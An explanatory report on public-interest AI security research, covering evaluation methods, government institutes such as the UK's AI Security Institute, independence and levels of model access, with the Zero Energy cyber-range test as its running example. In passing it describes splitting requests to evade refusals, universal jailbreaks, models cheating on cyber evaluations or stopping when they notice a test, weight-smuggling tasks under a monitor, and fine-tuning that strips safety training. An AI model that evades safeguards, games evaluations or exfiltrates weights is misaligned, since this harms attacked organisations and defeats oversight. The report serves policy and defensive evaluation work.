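# Independent AI security research in the public interest: how public institutes, universities and civil society produce evidence for policy

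## What is independent AI security research, and why do governments need it?

In independent AI security research, people outside the companies that build advanced AI systems study what those systems can do, how they fail and how people misuse them. They mainly study frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. A few companies build these models and hold most of the staff, computing power and data needed to examine them. But government institutes, universities and civil society groups also try to examine them. Their work counts as public-interest research when public benefit, rather than a developer's commercial interest, determines which questions they ask and what they publish.

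Governments can use the results directly. A ministry deciding whether power stations need stronger network defences has to know how current AI models could be used to attack a network. Most countries have no frontier developer, so their officials depend on foreign companies for the technology and, often, for what they know about its dangers.

### Safety, security and cybersecurity

AI safety is the study of whether AI systems behave as intended and how to prevent harm from their behaviour. AI security is the study of how people can attack, steal or misuse AI systems. Cybersecurity is older than both and protects computers and networks of every kind.

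The Paris Peace Forum, which convenes governments, companies and non-profits, and the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety centre, describe in *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) how the three communities work. Safety researchers study how a model behaves and provide defences against its misuse. AI security specialists protect the system itself, including its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Cybersecurity practitioners treat AI as one more part of a familiar sequence of attack steps.

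Sources differ on whether misuse, meaning a person using an AI system for a harmful or unauthorised purpose, belongs to safety or security. The Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA assign it first to safety. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as concerning unintentional harm and security as concerning deliberate attack, so misuse would fall under security.

In late 2026, an AI-powered hack left some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions down for days, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In a hypothetical attack on another benefits agency, a thief buys a stolen login to a company's account with an AI developer. He splits his request into harmless-looking pieces so that the model does not refuse. The model writes a program that exploits a flaw in an old server, and the thief uses it to reach the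 payment records.

An AI security specialist would see a stolen account, and a safety researcher would see refusal training that failed. The agency's own defenders would see an intrusion through an unpatched server, and might never learn that a model was involved. Each could fix the problem they saw. But the minister will want to know how much the model helped the thief, and whether a less skilled one could now do the same, and nobody can answer that from one set of records. The Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA find that the communities share no baseline on this point.

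### What an evaluation is

Much of the evidence comes from evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or can be prevented from doing. For example, METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks unaided, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025.

In one type of task in METR's collection, the model has to develop an attack on an image classifier by making tiny changes to a picture that cause the classifier to mislabel it. METR counts this among tasks that take a person about a day. The model works through a scaffold, which is software that lets it take a series of actions on a computer, and METR allowed it 32 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) per attempt. Each attempt either succeeds or fails, and METR's staff re-score an apparent success as a failure if the model achieved it only by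 cheating. METR bases its human comparison mostly on how long contractors took to do the tasks themselves.

METR used 170 tasks because a single task provides little evidence. It plotted success against the time a human needs and fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success on short tasks towards near-certain failure on long ones. The curve crossed 50% at tasks that take a human 2 hours 42 minutes. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Leaving out seven tasks that METR judged faulty raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes.

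Developers have since released much stronger models, but newer tests have similar parts. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the model started without passwords on a machine equipped for network attacks, and had to gain administrative control of the research section. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run. The comparison with humans is rougher in this test. AISI's staff had spent five months building the network and, as Engadget reported, had predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it.

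### Four questions about independence

For a test to be independent, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) requires that evaluators use their own judgement on methods and interpretation, and report what they find, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and model access. The paper adds two practical conditions, that evaluators can run and repeat the tests and that they can continue their work over time.

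In practice, independence depends mostly on who pays, who grants access, who can block publication and who chooses the research question. The table gives typical answers, but individual contracts differ.

| | Who pays? | Who grants access? | Who can block publication? | Who chooses the question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
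| Paid evaluator | The developer | The developer | Often the developer, by contract | The developer, or both in negotiation |
| State institute | The taxpayer | The developer, mostly by voluntary agreement | The government, which may hold back sensitive detail | The institute, within its government's priorities |
| University laboratory | Public or charitable grants, sometimes a developer's free credits | The developer for closed models; nobody for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download | Usually nobody, though a developer may withdraw access | The researchers, within what funders and access allow |

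Public funding does not guarantee an institute access to companies' models. Semafor reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British institute in September 2026. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the company controls the terms whether it commissions an evaluator or only invites one.

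An evaluator can also score well on one question and badly on another. METR chose which dangers to examine in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. Sato, writing for METR on the forum LessWrong, listed what a similar review had removed from METR's earlier report on GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He said that none of these cuts changed the conclusions, but readers cannot check this. METR's tests of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen in June 2025 do not raise this doubt, since its list of *Evaluation reports* marks them "No company involvement". It is therefore better to judge the independence of each evaluation than that of the organisation.

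University researchers choose their own questions but still face the access problem. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that teams that designed a test but did not control the computing power, funding and model access behind it had partial independence at most. A researcher who needs a company's credits for the next study has a reason to be lenient with that company in the current one, even if nobody there asks for it.

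### Why the market supplies too little evidence

Economists call something a public good when one person's use doesn't reduce what is left for others and nobody can be shut out of it. A stable climate is the usual example. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, applies the idea to AI safety as a whole, arguing that a company bears the full cost of safety measures but captures only part of the benefit, and that every company and country is tempted to wait for someone else to pay.

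The same reasoning applies to evidence. Suppose a test costs £2 million and its findings would save each of a hundred hospitals £50,000 in avoided damage (the figures are invented). Together the hospitals would save £5 million, so the test is well worth running. But no single hospital will pay £2 million to save £50,000, and once one buyer has paid and published the result, the other ninety-nine can read it for free. The developer could pay instead, and it gains when a test finds a flaw it can repair. But when the findings are bad, it also faces delayed releases and lost customers, while rivals and the public share the benefit.

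Unlike a stable climate, evidence becomes a public good only when it is published. Until then, its holder can withhold it from everyone else, and it does not help the hospitals. The power to block publication therefore matters a great deal, and a test that a company runs well but does not publish does not fill the gap.

Markets do produce some of this evidence. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, publishes a tracker of model behaviour on 17 benchmarks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the company says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Gray Swan also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. One Nvidia model came last on resistance to hidden malicious instructions. A few good free products do not refute the claim that markets underproduce this evidence, because that claim is about how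 much is produced and which questions go unasked.

States can step in because some gain enough from the evidence to pay for it alone. Blomquist and colleagues call these states a "privileged group", a term from the economist Mancur Olson. Other countries then benefit without contributing, much as the hospitals do.

### What developers' own testing leaves out

Developers test their models extensively, and most of the public data on model safety comes from them. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British government warned that developers' safety research followed no common standard of quality or consistency, and that neither governments nor other outsiders could verify the results. Some tests also require secret knowledge that only states hold, such as knowledge about weapons.

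Three years later, the complaint about verification still stands. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that their systems had hacked outside organisations, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argued in *Fortune* that the public knew only because the companies had chosen to tell it. Freedman has a stake in the argument because he runs Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification. The argument is also a little too strong, since the victim of a break-in may well notice it without being told. But an investigator needs the company's logs to trace the break-in to a test run inside an AI company.

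Developers can reasonably argue that they are best placed to assess their systems, because they built them, know how they trained them, and have far more computing power than any outsider. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, accordingly describes internal teams doing the main assessment, with third-party assessments used "where appropriate" to confirm claims or add expertise (Frontier Model Forum, 2025).

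Measured capability keeps rising with the computing power an evaluator can use, as the Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA note, so a poorly funded team will understate what a model can do. METR also relied, without verification, on OpenAI's assurances that the company had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically and that nobody had artificially suppressed the model's relevant capabilities. If an outside team with a small budget finds nothing dangerous, that is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe, though any danger it does find is real.

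Developers must test their models, and outsiders who want to do so need developers' information and a good deal of computing power. But this doesn't mean the public can rely on what developers choose to report. A developer can know the most about a risk and still spend too little on reducing it, a point that Kalkar and colleagues take from the economist Steven Shavell's work on safety regulation. And although developers know their models best, a security service may have a much clearer idea of the threat, including what an attacker lacks.

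The companies themselves accept much of the case for independent research. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI credits the US and UK institutes with work that led to concrete improvements in its systems. By July 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all wanted outside testing of frontier models before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), though the terms are still disputed.

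### From Bletchley Park to the new names

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first major international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The same month it turned its Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which it described as the first state-backed organisation devoted to advanced AI safety in the public interest. The institute's mission was to minimise "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute would not regulate AI, certify any system as safe or be responsible for decisions to release one.

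The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute that month, and other governments followed, including Canada's in 2024. In November 2024, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

In 2025 the British and American bodies dropped the word "safety" from their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which Tech Policy Press describes as working through voluntary agreements with developers. "Security" in the British name is broader than the research field of AI security and covers serious risks to national security and public safety. The founding paper had already included both safety and security in the institute's scope, along with social harms such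 as biased outputs and psychological damage, so the new name highlighted one part of an existing remit. The network later dropped "safety" too, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and shifted its work towards the science of evaluation.

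## How are government AI security institutes built, and what do they do?

A typical AI security institute is a small technical team inside an existing ministry or agency. Its staff test models, advise ministers and publish some of their findings, but they usually can't order a company to do anything. Britain's AISI says it is the largest government team working on AI safety and security.

### Britain's institute inside government

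AISI is part of a ministry and no Act of Parliament defines its job, so a government can move it or change its remit by announcement. Until July 2026 it belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Andy Burnham, the new Prime Minister, then broke up DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the other departments. He also created an AI Taskforce in his own office to run overall AI strategy, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

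The move brought the institute closer to the Prime Minister but drew criticism. In Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the decision "a big mistake". The institute was still producing major results in December, but these don't rule out the departures Hogarth warned about, because an institute can finish current projects while losing the people who would have designed the next ones.

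Some of the institute's influence has depended on individuals. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, so the person leading its technical work could speak directly to the Prime Minister. She then gave up both full-time jobs and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

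AISI says it receives £66 million per financial year and has more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026, HM Treasury promised an additional £120 million (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). It did not say over what period, so it is unclear how far the annual budget will rise. The equivalent American agency gets $10 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, less than an eighth of AISI's £66 million.

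### From a danger to a test

AISI exists to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. Its *Our Research Agenda* lists six areas of work: cyber misuse, criminal misuse, scientific knowledge that attackers could also use, autonomous systems that escape control, the manipulation of people, and the resilience of society as AI spreads.

On cyber misuse, staff first work with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises the country on protecting its networks, to identify attacks that could do serious harm. They then work out which skills a model would need for such an attack and write tasks to test each one. By the time of the agenda they had more than 80 automated tests, the hardest of which required roughly the skill of a cybersecurity expert.

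Automated tests are quick to run, but they often underestimate what a model can do. For example, a model may fail a task that it would have completed with one hint. So specialists in AI and cybersecurity also work with the model by hand to look for the upper limit of its abilities and the least human help it needs to finish a task. AISI calls this expert probing and considers it a better imitation of a sophisticated attacker than automated testing.

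AISI staff borrow methods from the nuclear and aviation industries to assess autonomous systems. One is fault tree analysis, in which an engineer starts with an accident and works backwards through the failures that could combine to cause it. AISI similarly divides a danger such as self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself across the internet, into smaller abilities that it can test separately. Its self-replication benchmark has 50 tasks. In one, the model has to smuggle out an AI model's weights while doing a legitimate job, and a second language model monitors it for theft.

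The institute shares much of what it learns privately with developers and officials. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release.

Its main public overview is the Frontier AI Trends Report, which first appeared in December 2025 and drew on two years of testing. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarised the findings. Models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. Safeguards also improved. The institute's testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, in one generation of models and several hours in the next. But the testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested.

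DSIT said that the Trends Report was not meant to recommend policy, but the institute has since moved closer to doing so. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, AI minister Narayan (2026) gave the institute a significant role in shaping technical standards and promised a first list of priority areas that afternoon. A standard for what developers should test falls short of a law, but choosing one requires judging which risks matter.

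### Inspect, the shared testing software

In 2024 AISI released Inspect, a free, open-source framework for writing and running evaluations. Each test has three main parts: a dataset of questions or tasks, a solver that controls how the model works on them, and a scorer that marks the result. The model may give a single reply or take a long series of actions on a computer. Inspect also logs each run and can confine the model to an isolated environment so that a test attack doesn't affect other systems.

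To study criminal misuse, AISI staff and other government departments wrote requests for help with crimes, such as how to embezzle from a company without alerting its auditors. They reworded these to make a large collection and put them to a variety of models. Another language model graded each answer as a refusal, an unsubstantial answer or a substantial one. If the test were written in Inspect, the requests would be the dataset, the instruction to reply once would be the solver, and the grading model would be the scorer.

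A researcher in Tokyo could then run the same test on another model by changing little more than the model's name. She could also change the solver to give the model a longer conversation with the supposed criminal. AISI lists the single exchange as a limitation of the test, and a real criminal who got a refusal would presumably try again.

According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, already use Inspect. They think it could become the industry standard and lower the cost of entry for new testing firms. But shared software alone does not make results comparable, because two teams can run the same task with different prompts and computing budgets and get quite different scores. If a widely used scorer contains an error, everyone who downloads it will make the same mistake, and the shared error will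 look like agreement.

### One model's passage through the institute

The December 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network, shows the whole process. OpenAI gave the institute a version of the model before release, under a voluntary arrangement. The model's cyber safeguards were off so that refusals would not hide what it could do. Finding out whether an attacker could get past the safeguards requires a separate test.

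Help Net Security reported that SpecterOps, an American security company, had helped the institute build the network and that the NCSC had helped review the network's security design. The network had separate corporate, management and research sections and automated protection on its machines.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an earlier and weakly defended range. Zero Energy has stronger security controls and, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), no deliberately planted route for an attacker to find. This makes success more impressive, but it also means that if every model had failed, nobody could have been sure the task was possible.

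The institute told the model to recover the scrambled form of the research section's administrator password, without further guidance. The model formed hypotheses about how the defences worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired its own tools. The median run used 73.1 million tokens. The earlier GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every completed run but took a median of 42.6 hours, nearly three times as long. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, which shows that the network was not an easy target.

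Staff then looked for reasons to doubt the result and found that they had misconfigured a router. The error let the model disguise its connections as coming from inside the network, so it could skip the first stage of the attack. Staff had also switched off one Windows protection for technical reasons, and no human defenders were watching. The models still broke into a well-protected network, but they had an easier start than the designers intended.

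The Prime Minister saw the findings before the public did, and before he spoke about AI on Monday 30 November, according to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. That day the institute also posted a letter to him from its two directors, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says that the letter had briefed him on the growing risks and that he asked the institute to publish it.

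On 1 December the institute published the test results and a technical report, and the NCSC advised organisations on how to respond. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) lists the NCSC's advice, which includes fixing vulnerabilities within hours rather than days and taking old systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them. Peter Haigh of the NCSC acknowledged that only the urgency of this advice was new. He also warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. This division of work is sensible because the institute can test models but has no special knowledge of how an organisation such as a hospital should change its network.

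Public coverage left out some of the detail. TRT Haber reported that the model had solved the test in 5 hours 18 minutes for $50. That must describe an unusually fast run, because the median run took about three times as long and cost more than three times as much. OpenAI said it had released the model with stricter safeguards than the tested version had, and that users need extra vetting for wider access.

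The institute did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The minister in the earlier benefits-agency example would therefore still not know the answer to her main question, whether a less skilled thief could now do the same. AISI's research agenda describes the kind of study that would help, in which some novices attempt cyber tasks with an AI model and others with only the internet.

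### Institutes elsewhere

In the United States, CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a measurement and standards agency in the Department of Commerce. It runs unclassified tests of models for dangers to national security, and in September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The Department of Commerce also expects it to protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation. This also makes it an advocate for the industry whose products it tests, a role AISI does not have in the same form.

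An executive order of June 2026 added a classified track by directing the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, to benchmark AI models. The NSA mostly can't publish its findings, whereas the small civilian body in the United States can. In early August, according to ITPro's *Reports*, the White House was preparing to meet Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to persuade them to submit their technology to security tests, following an executive order made on national security grounds. Reports suggested that the safeguards under discussion would remain voluntary.

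France set up its institute, INESIA, more cheaply in January 2025, as a partnership of existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria, without creating a new legal entity. The partners already had staff and laboratories, but INESIA depends on what each can spare. Japan placed its institute inside a public agency for information technology in 2024, and the institute has concentrated on guidance, such as how to plan an evaluation or a red-team exercise, in which testers play the attacker. Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years and gave academic research a large part in the work. Germany approved an institute only in June 2026.

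Unlike the other bodies, the European Union's AI Office is also a regulator. It is part of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. It can demand documents from a developer and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

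| | Legal status | Tests models itself | Funds outside research | Publishes results | Can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AISI | Part of the Cabinet Office | Yes | Yes | Yes, except sensitive work | No |
| US: CAISI | Part of a standards agency | Yes | Mostly research agreements rather than grants | Yes, for some models | No |
| France: INESIA | Partnership of existing public bodies | Through its members | Not a main role | Some, through its members | No |
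| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Office within a public agency | Some, but mainly guides others | Not a main role | Mainly guidance | No |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | Part of the federal innovation ministry | Some, through the national research council | Yes | Mainly academic research | No |
| EU: AI Office | Part of the European Commission | Yes, or through appointed experts | Yes, through EU programmes | Mainly guidance and a code of practice | Yes |

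### Research body or regulator

The British government has so far kept AISI a research body. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would give the institute binding regulatory functions. Lloyd (2025) replied for the government in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use, under laws such as those on data protection and equality.

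This works for a bank's lending software, which has an obvious use and regulator, but less well for a general-purpose model that can break into networks, because one customer may use it to write essays and another to attack a server. No existing regulator is responsible for the model itself.

In November 2026, a committee of MPs proposed a new regulator, separate from AISI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises the institute but points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when a company and the public body disagree about a risk. Under the proposal, ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, the institute would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. The proposed powers include pausing high-risk training and prohibiting a release, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House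 of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

There are good reasons to keep research and regulation apart. A company may show unfinished work to a research partner that will help fix it, but hide it from a regulator that could fine the company. An institute that advised a developer on its safeguards would find it awkward to condemn them later. And a regulator has to follow procedures that can withstand a court challenge, which would slow down researchers who need to change their tests every few months.

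But the first of these reasons has weakened. It assumes that developers will cooperate willingly with a body that has no powers, and in September 2026 AISI did not always get that cooperation. Anthropic decided not to submit its latest model, and the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access returned after 17 days.

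A separate regulator that can commission tests from the institute seems the better design for Britain, because it adds enforcement without turning the institute's researchers into inspectors. The regulator would still need some technical staff of its own to recognise evasive answers from developers. It is too early to judge the design against the EU's experience, because the AI Office has had its full powers for only a few months, too short a time to see whether developers tell it less than they tell AISI.

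### Open or classified work

Governments have sound reasons for keeping some tests secret. A realistic test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon contains information that a weapon-maker would want. Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which then score well because they were trained on the answers. An intelligence agency can compare a model with the methods of real attackers only if doing so doesn't reveal how the agency learned about those methods.

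AISI is partly open about its work. It says it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and research objectives, and its agenda leaves out the details of its work on dangerous science. But it published the Zero Energy result with a long list of weaknesses, including the faulty router, so any security specialist can decide how far to discount the result.

Only people with clearance can do this with a classified benchmark. If the National Security Agency made a similar mistake with a router, a few colleagues might catch it, but a hospital or an allied government without access would have to take the conclusion on trust. Classified testing can therefore inform a country's own military and intelligence decisions, but it does little to supply the public evidence that the market fails to produce. A government can reduce this loss of public evidence by publishing a secret test's conclusion,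 the testers' confidence in it and the kind of test they ran, while withholding the tasks.

### Security or wider social harms

AISI's change of name from "safety" to "security" in February 2025 began a dispute about what it should study. In DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse, and the institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

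Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected this focus. In a statement to Parliament the same day, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said that the government's plans for an AI industry depended on mitigating the risks of AI.

Critics thought the institute was abandoning people whom AI was already harming. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* reported that the technology site The Register joked that people could now enjoy biased, racist AI as long as they did not use it for terrorism or sex crimes. It also reported that commenters on the institute's LinkedIn page objected that safety covers much more than security. The AI Now Institute is an American research group that studies the power of technology companies. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*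 (2025) instead criticised the partnership with the defence laboratory as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence, where the group considers these systems a security risk in themselves.

The government also maintained that the institute's work would not change, but the wording on the institute's website did change. Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun* quotes Politico's comparison of the old and new versions. "Societal impacts" had become "societal resilience", and the new version no longer mentioned unequal outcomes, harm to individual welfare, or "public accountability" as a reason for testing models.

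Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, nevertheless defended the change. It saw the new name mainly as an attempt to please the Trump administration, but also argued that combining work on bias with work on catastrophic risk had made the work on catastrophic risk harder to advance, because opponents of the bias work would reject both. Hogarth insisted that the institute still took seriously the risk of losing control of very capable systems.

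The institute's research agenda supports him on this point, since autonomous systems are one of its six areas. The agenda also covers manipulation and the resilience of society, which are not security subjects in the ordinary sense. So the remit narrowed less than the new name suggests, and the critics are right mainly about bias and unequal treatment.

A narrow remit lets a team of about a hundred specialists concentrate on work that few other bodies can do, because it requires both secret knowledge of weapons and early access to models. Many universities can study whether a chatbot treats people unequally. The government has also given some social questions to other bodies, such as the AI Economics Institute, which it set up to study AI's effects on jobs and living standards. The October 2026 package gave that institute £23 million over three years.

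No comparable institution is responsible for bias, however. The government says equality law and the existing regulators already cover it, and the law does give a job applicant some protection if an employer's AI system marks her down because of her name. But those regulators usually first see a system after an employer has started using it. AISI often sees the underlying model before release, when the developer could still change it for every employer at once, but the government has told AISI to concentrate on other issues.

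## What kinds of access does an investigation need?

A developer can give an investigator anything from an ordinary customer account to the model's internal parameters and the minutes of the meeting that approved its release. With more access, she can rule out more explanations for a test result, for example when she is testing whether the model could help someone attack a company network.

### The public product

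Suppose a researcher builds a small test network and uses a customer account to ask a model to break into it. If the model succeeds, she has shown that it can break into that network. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls this a lower bound: the system can do at least this much, but it is unclear how far the ability carries over to other settings.

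If a researcher tests a model through an ordinary customer account and it refuses a request, she learns only that it refused that request from that account. She can't tell whether the model could have done the task, or whether a separate filter blocked the request before it reached the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that limits on customers' requests may leave her with too few runs for reliable statistics. By the time she finds a danger, the model is already on sale.

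The public product is still worth testing because it shows how refusals and filters work together for an ordinary user. But the developer can relax a filter, add a tool or send some users to a different model without changing the model a researcher tested. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the researcher's result may then describe a product that no longer exists.

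### A version with the safeguards off

Some evaluators get a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has not trained to refuse requests, or permission to switch off the filters. This lets them see what the model can do. AISI tested OpenAI's models this way on Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both broke into it.

So the answer to the network question changes from "it refuses" to "it can break into a hardened network by itself". But the public can't use this unprotected version. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's warning that a real attacker would also have to deal with the developer's safeguards and monitoring, get into the network in the first place, and avoid or outpace any security team. An evaluator who tests the same model with and without its safeguards can estimate how much protection they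 add. With only the unprotected version, she can describe the danger if the safeguards fail, but not how likely they are to fail.

Failures are harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed Zero Energy, but it had some success on other attack tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges using real software and hardware, the success rate on "Hard" challenges rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved an "Elite" challenge. Those challenges may be beyond both models, or the models may have needed better tools or a larger budget. Engadget reported that AISI treats even the models' successes on Zero Energy as a minimum estimate of their ability, because their novel behaviour suggested that they could do more.

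### Reasoning text and logs

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. An evaluator who can read this text and the log of actions may find out why a run failed. For example, three attacks on the test network might fail for different reasons. In the first, the model cannot get past the password protection. In the second, one of the evaluator's tools crashes. In the third, the model notes that the network looks like a test and stops trying. Only the first failure is evidence that the model lacks the ability.

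Logs can also give investigators reason to doubt a model's success. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. If a model reads the password in a file that the testers left behind by mistake, for example, it reaches the goal without showing that it could attack a real company.

However, the reasoning text is not a dependable record. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match their actual reasoning. An evaluator can follow up on a suspicious sentence, but if she finds none, the model may still have held back.

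Some developers also reveal log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next token. These make short tests more precise. Suppose a model gives the right one-word answer to a question about a network flaw 30% of the time. Ten attempts will usually produce between one and five right answers, which gives the evaluator only a rough estimate. She can get the 30% from the log-probabilities of a single query. Log-probabilities help less with a long attack, which involves thousands of token choices.

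### The argument over black-box access

An investigator with black-box access sees only a model's inputs and outputs, sometimes including its reasoning text. Outside tests of the leading models relied mainly on black-box access when Casper and colleagues wrote the paper that began the current debate about whether it is enough.

The main argument against relying on black-box testing is that nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so it can reveal failures but can't show that there are none. Testers also tend to find the failures they thought to look for. For example, a string of apparent gibberish might get the model to help with an attack, but a human tester would almost certainly never type it. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

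Companies had resisted deeper access. Casper and colleagues cite Google's 2021 claim to the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code. They call the claim unsubstantiated. Later in 2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* took a middle position. It argued that auditors need at least black-box access, because this tests how the system would behave in practice and carries less risk than deeper access. It also asked in which contexts auditors need more.

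Whether black-box access is enough to answer the network question depends on the result. It was enough to show that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into Zero Energy, and examining the model's parameters would not have made that finding much stronger. Black-box access gives much weaker support to a claim that a model can't carry out such an attack, or that its safeguards will hold.

Charnock and colleagues distinguish access to the model from information about it and time to test it, and argue that none of these can fully replace the others. For example, a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour) is very hard to find from outputs alone, even for an evaluator who has all the training data. They also report that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model. The evidence for its advantages comes from models with published parameters, so its value on the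 most capable closed models is still partly a prediction.

### Fine-tuning and the model's internals

An evaluator who can fine-tune a model can train it further on examples she chooses. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. In the network test, she could take a model that had failed, train it on worked examples of break-ins and repeat the test. If the model then succeeds, its first failure was poor evidence of what a determined attacker could get from it.

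A researcher who fine-tunes a model may not be able to tell whether the training uncovered an ability or taught a new one. The result matters most if attackers can fine-tune the model too, either because the developer sells fine-tuning as a service or because someone has stolen the weights.

Researchers don't agree on what to call access that lets an evaluator fine-tune a model. Casper and colleagues count it as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues put training on an evaluator's own data under "grey-box" access, meaning limited access to the internals. A test report therefore has to list what the evaluator could do.

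White-box access gives the evaluator the weights, the activations (the numbers inside the model as it processes a request) and the gradients, which show how small changes would affect the output. She can use the gradients to calculate which changes to a request are most likely to overcome a refusal, instead of guessing. She can also alter the activations directly, which researchers call a latent-space attack. This can reveal hidden weaknesses quickly, but it may also cause failures that no user could cause by typing.

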